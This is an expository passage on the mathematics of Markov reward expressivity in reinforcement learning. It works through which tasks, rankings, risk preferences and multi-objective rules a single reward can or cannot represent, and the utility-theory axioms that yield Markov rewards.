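The formula limits the rankings that a reward function can produce. Two policies with the same occupancy measure tie under every reward function. If one policy's occupancy measure is an average of two others, its return is the same average of their returns, so it can't rank above both or below both. If switching from policy A to B changes the occupancy measure in the same way as switching from C to D, both switches raise the return or neither does.

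Expected return can be nonlinear in the policy's probabilities. If the agent earns a reward only by taking action 2 in state 1 and then action 2 in state 2, its return is proportional to $pq$. In the two-state example, though, $J$ is linear in $p$ and $q$ because the agent's actions don't affect which states it visits.

### The two-state example in full

Write $r(i, j)$ for the average reward for taking action $j$ in state $i$. Then

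$$J(p,q) = 5\big[(1-p)\,r(1,1) + p\,r(1,2) + (1-q)\,r(2,1) + q\,r(2,2)\big] = c + ap + bq,$$

where $c = 5[r(1,1) + r(2,1)]$ is the return of policy 11, $a = 5[r(1,2) - r(1,1)]$ is the gain from switching to action 2 in state 1, and $b = 5[r(2,2) - r(2,1)]$ is the gain from switching in state 2. The corners have returns

$$J(11) = c, \quad J(12) = c + b, \quad J(21) = c + a, \quad J(22) = c + a + b,$$

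so every Markov reward satisfies

$$J(11) + J(22) = J(12) + J(21).$$

If 12 and 21 both ranked above 11 and 22, the right side would be larger than the left. So no reward can express the task "take action 2 in exactly one of the two states". Abel and his co-authors compare this task to *exclusive or*, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

The ranking of the corners depends only on the signs of $a$, $b$, $a + b$ and $a - b$. The four lines where one of these is zero divide the plane of possible $(a, b)$ into 8 sectors, separated by 8 rays that meet at the origin. The 8 sectors, the 8 rays and the origin each give a different ranking, so 17 of the 75 total preorders are expressible.

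| Classes in the ranking | Expressible example | Expressible | All total preorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (no ties) | $22 \succ 21 \succ 12 \succ 11$ | 8 | 24 |
| Three | $22 \succ 21 \sim 12 \succ 11$ | 4 | 36 |
| Two | $21 \sim 22 \succ 11 \sim 12$ | 4 | 14 |
| One | $11 \sim 12 \sim 21 \sim 22$ | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 17 | 75 |

In an expressible ranking without ties, the best and worst policies must choose different actions in both states. Any of the four policies can be best, which determines the worst, and the other two can come in either order. This makes eight expressible rankings out of 24, or a third. With a third state of the same kind, there are eight deterministic policies and 40,320 rankings without ties, of which 96 are expressible, or one in 420.

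Markov rewards can express a larger share of sets of acceptable policies than of rankings. The four corners can be divided into acceptable and unacceptable policies in 14 ways, with at least one of each. If every acceptable policy only has to beat every unacceptable one, 12 of these are expressible, all except {12, 21} and {11, 22}. If the acceptable policies must also tie, 8 are expressible, namely the four single policies and the four pairs that differ in one state. Sets of three cannot be expressed in this case because the equation implies that if three corners tie, the fourth ties with them.

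On the whole square, changing $c$ doesn't affect the ranking, and neither does multiplying $a$ and $b$ by the same positive number. Every expressible ranking is therefore either total indifference, when $a = b = 0$, or determined by the direction of $(a, b)$. In the second case, $J$ increases fastest in that direction, and tied policies lie on straight lines at right angles to it. For example, $J = 10p + 5q$ increases fastest in the direction $(2, 1)$. The same is true in any finite environment if we replace the square with the set of occupancy measures.

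The best policies therefore form a corner of the square, an edge or the whole square. Skalse and Abate state more generally that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones if and only if it consists of all policies that use only allowed actions, for some non-empty list of allowed actions in each state. (Here "optimal" must mean best from every state, because a policy can have the highest $J$ and still act badly in states it never visits.) A reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others makes exactly these policies optimal. Any mixture of allowed actions is also allowed, so no Markov reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy.

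### Two kinds of failure

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of the deterministic policies, and a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. A trajectory ordering can express an instruction like "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least the halfway point within twenty". The paper proves that for each kind, there is a task in some environment that no Markov reward function can express.

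The exclusive-or task serves as the counterexample for all three. For trajectories, suppose the agent makes one choice in state 1 and then one in state 2, and the good trajectories are those with two different actions. The two good trajectories have a total return of

$$[r(1,1) + \gamma\, r(2,2)] + [r(1,2) + \gamma\, r(2,1)],$$

and the two bad ones have the same total, because they contain the same four rewards in different pairs. The good ones can't both have higher returns than the bad ones. The paper also mentions a grid world in which the agent should always move in the same direction. If always going left and always going up were both optimal, then going left in some squares and up in others would be optimal too.

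Abel and his co-authors show that changing the transition function or the discount factor doesn't make the exclusive-or task expressible. The equation for the corners may not hold in other environments, so the argument uses the *policy improvement theorem* instead. Assume for simplicity that every policy visits both states. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it. Suppose 12 is optimal and 21 isn't. Then changing one action in 21 improves it, but that gives 11 or 22, which should be worse. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so 11 and 22 are optimal as well.

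This is the *entailment* type of failure, in which the values of some policies constrain the values of others. In an example of the simpler *steady-state* type, the agent starts in state 1 and never leaves, so policies 21 and 22 have the same occupancy measure and no reward can make 21 the only acceptable policy.

Bowling and colleagues object that steady-state failures depend on states the agent never reaches, and their framework ranks policies that differ only in those states as equal. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, also excludes such cases by calling a task *consistent* only if no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. A designer who cares about behaviour in those states can consider environments where the agent reaches them. The objection doesn't apply to the exclusive-or task, where the agent visits both states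 and all four policies have different occupancy measures. Bowling and colleagues exclude that task with an axiom about how preferences behave over time.

### Finding a reward or proving there is none

Once the environment is fixed, the occupancy measures are known numbers and only the rewards are unknown. The requirement that $\pi_1$ rank above $\pi_2$ becomes

$$\sum_{s,a,s'} R(s,a,s')\,\big[d^{\pi_1}(s,a,s') - d^{\pi_2}(s,a,s')\big] > 0,$$

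which is a linear inequality in the rewards. Finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities is a *linear programming* problem, for which efficient methods exist.

For a set of acceptable policies that must all tie, the algorithm in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* works as follows:

1. List the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.
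2. Compute the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and the fringe.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and require that return to exceed the return of every fringe policy by at least $\epsilon$.
4. Find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If $\epsilon$ is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because of the policy improvement theorem. A series of improvements, each in a single state, leads from any policy to an optimal one. A series that starts from an acceptable policy cannot leave the set, because it would have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse. The optimal policy it reaches is therefore acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must then pass through the fringe to enter the set, so the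 starting policy is no better than some fringe policy. With ten states and four actions, each acceptable policy differs from 30 others in exactly one state, so two acceptable policies have at most 60 fringe policies, out of more than a million deterministic policies.

In the two-state example, the acceptable set {21, 22} has the fringe {11, 12}. The two acceptable policies tie only if $b = 0$, and their margin over the fringe is $a$, so a reward for action 2 in state 1 is enough. The set {12, 21} has the fringe {11, 22}, and its policies tie only if $a = b$. Beating 11 and 22 by $\epsilon$ then requires $a \ge \epsilon$ and $-a \ge \epsilon$, respectively. The largest possible $\epsilon$ is therefore 0, so no suitable reward exists.

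Every failure has an explanation of this kind, by a standard theorem on linear inequalities. If no reward satisfies a finite list of strict preferences and ties, some weighted sum of the requirements cancels to the contradiction $0 > 0$. Miura gives a geometric version for the case where acceptable policies need not tie. A Markov reward can put all acceptable policies above a threshold and all unacceptable ones below it exactly when no average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures equals an average of the unacceptable ones'. The exclusive-or task fails this condition because the midpoint of the occupancy measures of 12 and 21 is also the midpoint of those of 11 and 22.

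For orderings of policies, the linear program has one constraint for each comparison in the task. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the written-out ranking, so it is efficient only relative to that length.

The rewards must also be free to take any value. Abel and his co-authors prove that if each reward must be 0 or 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof translates logical formulas into rankings. Each statement and its negation become two final states, and the ranking forces one to have reward 1 and the other 0. A clause such as "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to one of three final states at random. Ranking this action above one that always earns 0 forces at least one of the three to have reward 1. Rewards that produce the ranking would therefore show which statements to make true to satisfy the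 formula.

Alice can look for one reward that works in several environments by combining the conditions from all of them into one linear program. Such a reward may not exist, even if each environment has a reward that works on its own. In the paper's example, the agent should take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second, the effects are swapped. The right policy ends up staying in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so the two environments need opposite rewards.

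That example assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If they can also depend on the action, rewarding the two correct choices works in both environments. But for other tasks, no single reward function works across environments. One such task is the ranking $22 \succ 21 \sim 12 \succ 11$ in the usual two-state environment and in one where the state at every step, including the first, is state 1 with probability 3/4. For 21 and 12 to tie in the first environment, the extra reward per visit for choosing action 2 over action 1 must be the same in both states. For them to tie in the second, it must be three times as large in state 2 as in state 1. Both conditions hold only if the extra reward is zero in both states, but then 22 ties with 11.

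In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest another use for the algorithm: if it finds no reward, the state may lack information that the task requires. Suppose the state also records the action that the agent last took in the other state. Then a reward of 1 whenever the current action differs from that one ranks 12 and 21 above 11 and 22.

### How often do rewards fail?

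To see whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and his co-authors ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities, and the set contained two policies. They varied one factor at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the number of acceptable policies, the randomness of the transitions or how much the acceptable policies differed. For each setting, they tested 200 random sets and recorded the share that a Markov reward function could express.

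The share of acceptable-policy sets that a Markov reward function could express was below 100% in nearly every setting. It was higher when acceptable policies only had to beat unacceptable ones than when they also had to tie with one another. It fell as the sets grew, and the most striking decline came as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. Abel and his co-authors warn that these trends probably depend on the environments they chose.

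By the rule about allowed actions, if every policy visits every state, two deterministic policies can't be the only optimal ones if they differ in more than one state. If they differed in two states, for example, combining their actions would give two more optimal policies. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and 3,240 pairs of them, of which 324, or 10%, differ in a single state. With five states and three actions, the share is about 4%.

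These shares apply to tasks drawn at random, but designers don't choose tasks that way. Most random pairs of policies have nothing in common that would make someone want exactly those two. The more informative examples are tasks that are easy to describe but that no Markov reward function can express, such as always moving in the same direction.

### Several rewards

Skalse and Abate examine three families of objectives that have practical uses. In the first, the designer has several Markov rewards with expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ and a rule for ranking policies by these returns. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward gives the same ranking in the same environment with the same discount factor.

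They prove that if any single reward, with expected return $J$, gives the rule's ranking, then a weighted sum $w_1 R_1 + \dots + w_k R_k$ does too. The rule uses only the returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$, so two policies with the same returns tie and must have the same $J$. Any change in occupancy measure that leaves every $J_i$ unchanged therefore leaves $J$ unchanged. $J$ and the $J_i$ are all linear in the occupancy measure, and a linear function that stays constant whenever $J_1, \dots, J_k$ do must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. This step also requires the occupancy measures of actual policies to cover enough directions. They do, because they fill a solid region of the smallest flat space that contains them, just as the policies $(p, q)$ fill a square rather than a curve.

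Skalse and Abate compare the result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem concerns a group that maximizes expected utility, as does each of its members. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, then its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the reinforcement learning result, the rewards take the place of the members. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't apply directly, because it assumes finitely many outcomes and considers all lotteries over them. In reinforcement learning, there can be infinitely many trajectories, and only some lotteries over them come from a policy.

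The result excludes most rules that aren't weighted sums. The table shows when four common rules for combining two rewards reduce to a single Markov reward. A reward is *trivial* if all policies tie under it, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank the policies identically.

| Rule | Ranking | Reduces to one Markov reward only if |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | By $J_1$, with $J_2$ breaking ties | one reward is trivial, or the two give identical or opposite rankings |
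| Worst case | By the lower of $J_1$ and $J_2$ | one return is never above the other, or the rewards are equivalent |
| Targets | By the number of returns that reach their target | each target is within reach of every policy or of none |
| Constraint | By $J_1$ up to a threshold $c$, then by $J_2$ | $J_1$ never exceeds $c$ or never falls below it, or the rewards are equivalent |

(Skalse and Abate leave out equivalent rewards in the worst-case rule. They reduce to one reward because the lower return rises whenever both returns do.)

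The worst-case rule can express the exclusive-or task. Suppose the first reward gives 0.2 for action 2 and the second gives 0.2 for action 1. Then $J_1 = p + q$ and $J_2 = 2 - p - q$. The lower of the two is $1 - |p + q - 1|$, the continuous score that no Markov reward can match.

The four rules do not require a non-stationary policy, because they use only expected returns, and for every history-dependent policy, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected returns. Skalse and Abate suggest otherwise when they give intuition for their result, saying that such rules may require a non-stationary policy that favours whichever reward has fallen behind. The agent may need to randomize, however. If there is one state and two actions, each of which gives a different reward, the worst-case rule favours tossing a fair coin at every step, but no Markov reward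 can make the coin toss better than both actions.

### Risk

The second family consists of risk-averse objectives. Someone may prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble has a higher average. Economists model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the returns before averaging. The guaranteed return then has a value of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the gamble $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. To do the same with a Markov reward, the designer would need a new reward function whose return on every trajectory is the square root of the original return.

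Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma \ge 0.5$, no Markov reward can express risk aversion over the returns of another, non-trivial Markov reward. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories identically, one return must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This excludes the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic functions that economists commonly use for risk aversion.

Suppose three state–action pairs have rewards 0, 1 and 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Repeating the middle pair forever gives a return of 10. A trajectory that uses only the other two pairs has the same return if it uses the best pair at steps whose discount weights add up to 2.5, a quarter of the total. A second reward function that ranks trajectories the same way must also give these two trajectories equal returns, so its reward for the middle pair must lie a quarter of the way from its reward for the worst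 pair to its reward for the best. The same argument applies to any three pairs, so all the gaps between rewards must keep their proportions.

The argument needs a choice of steps whose weights add up to exactly 2.5. For $\gamma \ge 0.5$, sums of different powers of $\gamma$ can reach every number from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma = 1/3$, no choice gives a total between 0.5 and 1, because the first weight is 1 and all the others add up to only 0.5.

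Skalse and Abate leave open whether their theorem needs the condition on $\gamma$, but the theorem can't hold for every discount factor. Suppose $\gamma = 0.1$, and one reward function has the values 0, 1 and 4 where another has 0, 2 and 4. Under both, the first step at which two trajectories differ in reward determines which is better, because all later steps together can change the return by less than half the smallest gap at that step. The two functions therefore rank all trajectories identically, although the gaps between their values have different proportions. This exception matters little in practice, since designers usually set $\gamma$ to 0.9 or more.

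A more important qualification is that the theorem compares all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including ones that the environment makes impossible. If each state can be reached in only one way, as in a tree, the state identifies the whole history. The designer can then produce any transformation of the return by choosing the rewards at the ends of the branches. But this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the same rewards would lead to different behaviour in other environments.

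The theorem also concerns trajectories, so it doesn't immediately show which rankings of policies are impossible. The two-state example provides an impossible ranking. Let action 2 earn 1 in both states, and rank policies by expected return minus four times the variance of the return. Policy 22 always gets 10 and policy 11 always gets 0. Policies 12 and 21 get 5 on average, with a variance of about 1.32, so they score about −0.26. The ranking is $22 \succ 11 \succ 12 \sim 21$, which isn't among the 17.

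Aversion to variance can also give the agent a reason to remember past rewards. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If both initial rewards are equally likely and the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, which guarantees a total of 1. No stationary policy can follow this plan if the state doesn't record the first reward, but every Markov reward has an optimal stationary policy.

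### What the agent could have done

The third family, which Skalse and Abate call *modal tasks*, depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. "Always be able to return to the start" is an example. A robot vacuum cleaner with this task has to avoid places from which it couldn't get back to its dock, such as the bottom of a step it can't climb, but it doesn't have to go back. Skalse and Abate represent such a task by a *modal reward* $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, T)$, which can depend on the current state, the action and the whole transition function $T$.

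In any single environment, a Markov reward can express every modal task, because $T$ is fixed. The designer can compute $R^{\Diamond}$ for each state and action and use the values as an ordinary reward. For the vacuum cleaner, this means finding every place it can't return from and attaching a penalty to each.

A single Markov reward can give the same ranking as a modal reward under every transition function only if the task wasn't really modal. Skalse and Abate note that this follows directly from their definitions, so their case against Markov rewards here is practical. Finding every place from which the agent can't return takes a detailed model of the environment, and reinforcement learning is largely meant to let agents pursue tasks in environments nobody has modelled. If someone later builds a ramp beside the step, the old penalties will keep the vacuum cleaner out of a room it could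 now leave.

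## Which axioms turn a preference into a reward?

The linear programs in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* take a ranking of policies in one known environment and search for a reward that fits it. An older approach from economics starts with preferences over outcomes and looks for conditions, or *axioms*, under which those preferences amount to maximizing an expected number. With one further axiom, that number breaks up into Markov rewards that work in every environment.

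### From preferences to utilities

Suppose Alice can compare *lotteries* over histories, where a lottery gives probabilities to finitely many histories. Write $pA + (1-p)C$ for the lottery that leads to $A$ with probability $p$ and to $C$ otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, first published in 1944, rests on four axioms. Completeness and transitivity make her preference a total preorder, as Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, also describes it in a version of the proof that a computer can check. The other two axioms are:

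- *Independence*: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $A \succeq B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$.
- *Continuity*: if $A \succeq B \succeq C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence and continuity with food. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana. One coin gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and a second coin with the same weighting gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. By independence, this person must prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting. If they like chocolate least of the three, continuity requires that some gamble between the apple and the chocolate be exactly as good to them as the banana.

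The theorem is that a preference satisfies all four axioms if and only if some *utility* function $u$ on histories represents it:

$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}_A[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_B[u].$$

The function is unique once Alice has chosen a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

Continuity gives each history a utility, and independence makes a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average over its histories. Suppose a cleaning run can leave the flat clean, half clean or dirty, with a utility of 1 for clean and 0 for dirty. By continuity, some gamble between a clean and a dirty flat is exactly as good as a half-clean one. If that gamble has a 70% chance of a clean flat, the half-clean flat has a utility of 0.7. Now consider a lottery with an even chance of a half-clean or a dirty flat. By independence, Alice can replace the half-clean flat with its equivalent gamble, which leaves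 a 35% chance of a clean flat and otherwise a dirty one. The lottery's utility is therefore 0.35, the average of 0.7 and 0.

A penalty on variance satisfies the other three axioms but not independence. Suppose returns are 0 or 1 and Alice subtracts twice the variance from the average. A certain return of 0 and an even chance of 0 or 1 both score 0, so she is indifferent between them. If she mixes each evenly with a certain return of 0, the first still scores 0, but the second becomes a one-in-four chance of 1 and scores −0.125, so she now prefers the first.

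### Why a utility is not yet a Markov reward

Any utility over histories yields a reward of a kind. When a step $t$, meaning one observation and one action, follows a history $h$, Bowling and colleagues define its reward as the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, but each change may depend on everything that came before it. The two-state example has only four possible steps but more than a trillion histories of length 20, and each history could have its own utility.

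The exclusive-or task, in which the agent should take action 2 in exactly one state, has such a utility. Let $u$ be 1 if the agent's first action in state 1 differs from its first action in state 2, and 0 otherwise. For long histories, the expected utility of policy $(p, q)$ approaches $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$, which ranks policies 12 and 21 above 11 and 22. The task therefore fits all four axioms, but its reward for action 2 in state 2 has to depend on what the agent did in state 1.

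### The fifth axiom

In a discounted sum, putting a step $t$ in front of two histories shrinks the difference between them by the discount factor. Bowling and colleagues turn this property into an axiom. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with step $t$ placed before every history, and let $\gamma(t)$ be a number from 0 to 1. The property is

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

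An axiom about preferences can't mention utilities, so they move the negative terms across and divide by $1 + \gamma(t)$. Each side then becomes the expected utility of a lottery, which gives *temporal γ-indifference*:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

If $\gamma(t) = 1$, both lotteries are fair coin tosses between $A$ and $B$, and they differ only in whether the step delays $A$ or $B$. Alice must be indifferent between the lotteries, even if she much prefers $A$ to $B$.

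Their *Markov Reward Theorem* is that a preference satisfies the five axioms if and only if it has a utility with $u = 0$ for the empty history and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

For the main step of the proof, let $A$ be the history $h$ and $B$ the empty history. The equation for differences becomes $u(t \cdot h) - u(t) = \gamma(t)\,u(h)$. Defining $r(t)$ as $u(t)$ gives the result.

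Alice's answers to questions about gambles determine both functions. Let $x$ be the step of taking action 2 in state 1. Suppose she finds one $x$ for certain exactly as good as a 10/19 chance of two in a row, with nothing otherwise. The axiom makes this break-even chance $1/(1+\gamma(x))$, so $\gamma(x) = 0.9$. Let $r(x) = 2$ set the scale. If taking action 2 in state 2 is as good as an even chance of $x$ or nothing, its reward is 1. With a discount of 0.9 for every step and no reward for action 1, a history that earns 2, 1, 0 and 2 has the utility

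$$2 + 0.9\,(1 + 0.9\,(0 + 0.9 \cdot 2)) = 4.358.$$

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers rewards and discounts in this way, using only single steps and the same steps repeated. (A step with zero reward needs a different test, because repeating it has zero utility under any discount.)

The exclusive-or task violates the fifth axiom. In state 2, Alice prefers action 2 if action 1 was taken in state 1, and action 1 if action 2 was taken. A discount can shrink or remove a difference but can't reverse it, so the first preference requires action 2 in state 2 to be better than action 1 on its own, and the second requires it to be worse.

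### Why the discount may vary

The theorem allows a different discount for every step, whereas a Markov reward as defined earlier comes with one fixed $\gamma$. This changes which rankings are possible. In the two-state example, let action 2 earn 2 and action 1 earn −2 in state 1, and let state 2 earn nothing. Let every step have a discount of 0.5, except that action 2 in state 2 has a discount of 1. A policy's return is its average reward per step divided by one minus its average discount:

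| Policy | Average reward | Average discount | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 12 | −1 | 0.75 | −4 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 22 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 |

Action 2 in state 2 gives the future more weight, which helps when the future is good and hurts when it is bad. The ranking is $22 \succ 21 \succ 11 \succ 12$. No Markov reward with a fixed discount can produce it in this environment, because the best and worst policies would have to choose different actions in both states, and here both choose action 2 in state 2.

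Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar case with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. With a fixed discount factor $\gamma$, each extra step on a path before jumping moves a plan's value the same fraction, $1 - \gamma$, of the way towards the value of staying on that path forever.

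Suppose that jumping at once is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, and that walking one more step first lowers these values to 60 and 70. On the high path, the extra step moves the value half the way from 70 to 50, the value of staying forever, so $\gamma = 0.5$. On the middle path, it moves the value an eighth of the way from 80 to 0, so $\gamma = 0.875$. If $\gamma$ were 0.9 on both paths and the values of jumping and waiting stayed the same, staying forever would be worth −30 on the high path and −20 on the middle one. Pitis reports these two values for his example and points out that they reverse the order of the paths.

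A fixed discount can still be enough to find the best policy. Pitis proves that exactly one decision process with a fixed discount below 1 has optimal values that match the true utility of the optimal policy. Its values for other policies may be wrong, which matters when the aim is to rank all policies.

His axioms concern *prospects*, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy. He avoids using trajectories alone because they don't settle how to judge risks the agent ran and escaped. He avoids using policies alone because the better of two policies can depend on where the agent starts. His central axiom, *dynamic consistency*, requires the agent's preference between two later plans to be the same just before and just after it takes an action.

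*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a simpler condition, *memorylessness*. If two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same past before both must not change which is better. So $u(A)$ and $u(t \cdot A)$ represent the same preference over the lotteries $A$ that can follow a step $t$. Since utilities are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, $u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(A)$ for some positive multiplier $m(t)$.

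| Work | What Alice compares | Main sequential axiom | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Lotteries over prospects | Dynamic consistency | Depends on state and action, may exceed 1 if long-run discounting remains |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number for each transition |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 for each step |

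The last two axioms are nearly equivalent. Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if discounts may exceed 1 and are always positive. The second condition is needed because a discount of zero erases all differences in what follows. Tasks that end need a discount of zero at the end, so even a game with a discount of 0.9 per move doesn't have a constant discount.

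Memorylessness alone permits odd preferences. Suppose a journey has two halves, with two routes for each. In the first half, the better route earns 1, and the worse one earns nothing but doubles the value of whatever follows. In the second half, the better route is worth 5 and the worse one 4. Taking both better routes gives 6, while taking both worse ones gives 8. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such preferences with a stronger axiom, *additivity*, under which the past can't change how much a later difference matters compared with other differences. Every multiplier on later value is then 1, and the utility is the sum of the rewards.

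### Without continuity

Strict priority for safety violates continuity. If Alice would rather have a dirty flat than accept any risk of injuring a child, then no gamble between a clean flat and an injury is as good to her as a dirty flat without being better or worse. Under the other three axioms, a list of utilities compared lexicographically can represent her preference in place of a single number.

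Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events. With memorylessness, each event $e$ has a list of rewards $r(e)$, and the recursion keeps its form:

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau).$$

The multiplier $\Gamma(e)$ is now a matrix that lets a high-priority part of the future affect a lower-priority entry, but never the reverse. The "Safety First" condition reduces the list to two entries: minus the probability of an unsafe outcome, and a sum of rewards that counts only the cases that end safely. If an event has a reward of 5 and there is a 10% chance that what follows is unsafe, the event contributes 4.5 to the second entry.

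They also prove that some deterministic stationary policy is best from every starting state, as with ordinary rewards. Their proof assumes that $\Gamma(e)$ shrinks every entry of the list, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the Safety First case, where the multiplier for safety is exactly 1. The claim that a finite list is always enough also needs a further condition, because someone who considers each longer history infinitely better than every shorter one can satisfy all the axioms but would need infinitely many entries.

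### Testing independence in one environment

The axioms apply to all lotteries over histories, but the policies in a given environment produce only some of them. In the two-state example, no policy can guarantee that the agent starts in state 1. Stationary policies are even more limited, because a mixture of two of them may produce a lottery that no single stationary policy produces.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin once, at the start, and then follows either 12 or 21 forever. If it is in state 1 at both of the first two steps, it always takes the same action twice. To take each action half of the time in state 1, a stationary policy needs $p = 1/2$, but then it takes the same action twice only half of the time. The policy (1/2, 1/2) has the same occupancy measure as the coin toss, so the two tie under every Markov reward with a fixed discount. They are still different lotteries over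 trajectories. (A history-dependent policy can reproduce the coin toss by choosing its first action at random and then staying with the policy which that action belongs to.)

Overlooking this difference can invalidate a test of independence. Under the exclusive-or utility, 12 and 21 each have an expected utility of 1, and so does the coin toss between them, but the policy (1/2, 1/2) has an expected utility of only 1/2. Someone who mistook this policy for the coin toss would conclude that Alice violates independence, even though she ranks policies by expected utility.

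Whether a ranking of stationary policies, such as those Subramani and colleagues study, satisfies independence therefore depends entirely on the wider preferences behind it. A Markov reward can fit Alice's ranking of the four corners even if her wider preferences break an axiom. For example, strict priority for $p$ violates continuity but ranks the corners exactly as $J = 10p + 5q$ does. The five axioms guarantee a reward in every environment, but a reward may exist in a particular environment without them.

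Testing independence directly requires asking Alice about lotteries that the agent may never face. Pitis objects that arbitrary lotteries over streams of outcomes are entirely hypothetical, since the agent never chooses between them. He considers his own lotteries over prospects slightly less hypothetical, because a designer who sets the agent's starting beliefs faces a similar choice.

### The case for and against independence

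Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence with the example of a coin that has landed out of sight. On heads, Alice gets $C$ whatever she chose. On tails, she gets her choice of $A$ or $B$, and she prefers $A$. Since her choice matters only on tails, she should choose $A$ even before she sees the coin.

Many people nevertheless violate independence. Li calls it often the most controversial of the axioms and cites the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. One version has two choices:

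| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$1 million for certain | 10% chance of \$5 million, 89% chance of \$1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of \$1 million | 10% chance of \$5 million |

Many people take the first option in choice 1 and the second in choice 2. But within each choice, both options give the same outcome with 89% probability, which is \$1 million in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2. For the remaining 11%, both choices offer the same alternatives, either \$1 million or a 10/11 chance of \$5 million. By independence, the shared 89% can't affect which option a person prefers.

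Such preferences can lead someone to abandon a plan. Suppose a draw first eliminates the player with probability 89%, and a player who survives chooses between the certain million and the gamble. Beforehand, someone with the Allais preferences plans to gamble, as in choice 2, but after surviving they may prefer the certain million. Like the money-pump argument, this one is weaker if Alice chooses a whole policy once and the agent carries it out without choosing again.

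Bowling and colleagues isolate the part of independence that they find hardest to reject. Under *sequential consistency*, what it is best to do after some history can't depend on what would have happened in histories that didn't occur. Limits on averages violate this condition. Suppose Alice wants as much dust collected as possible, provided that average noise stays at or below a limit:

| Plan | Dust | Noise relative to the limit |
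|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 above |
| C | 0 | 1 below |

She prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides between A and C, or between B and C. Both mixtures respect the limit, but she prefers the one with B because it collects 2.5 on average, while the one with A collects 0.5. When the coin lands on B, the machine may be loud only because it would have been quiet if the coin had landed on C.

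This seems a weak justification if the machine runs only once. But if it runs every day, the quiet days really happen, and limiting the average is a common way to regulate noise. Independence is therefore more convincing when each run matters by itself than when Alice cares about the pattern across many runs.

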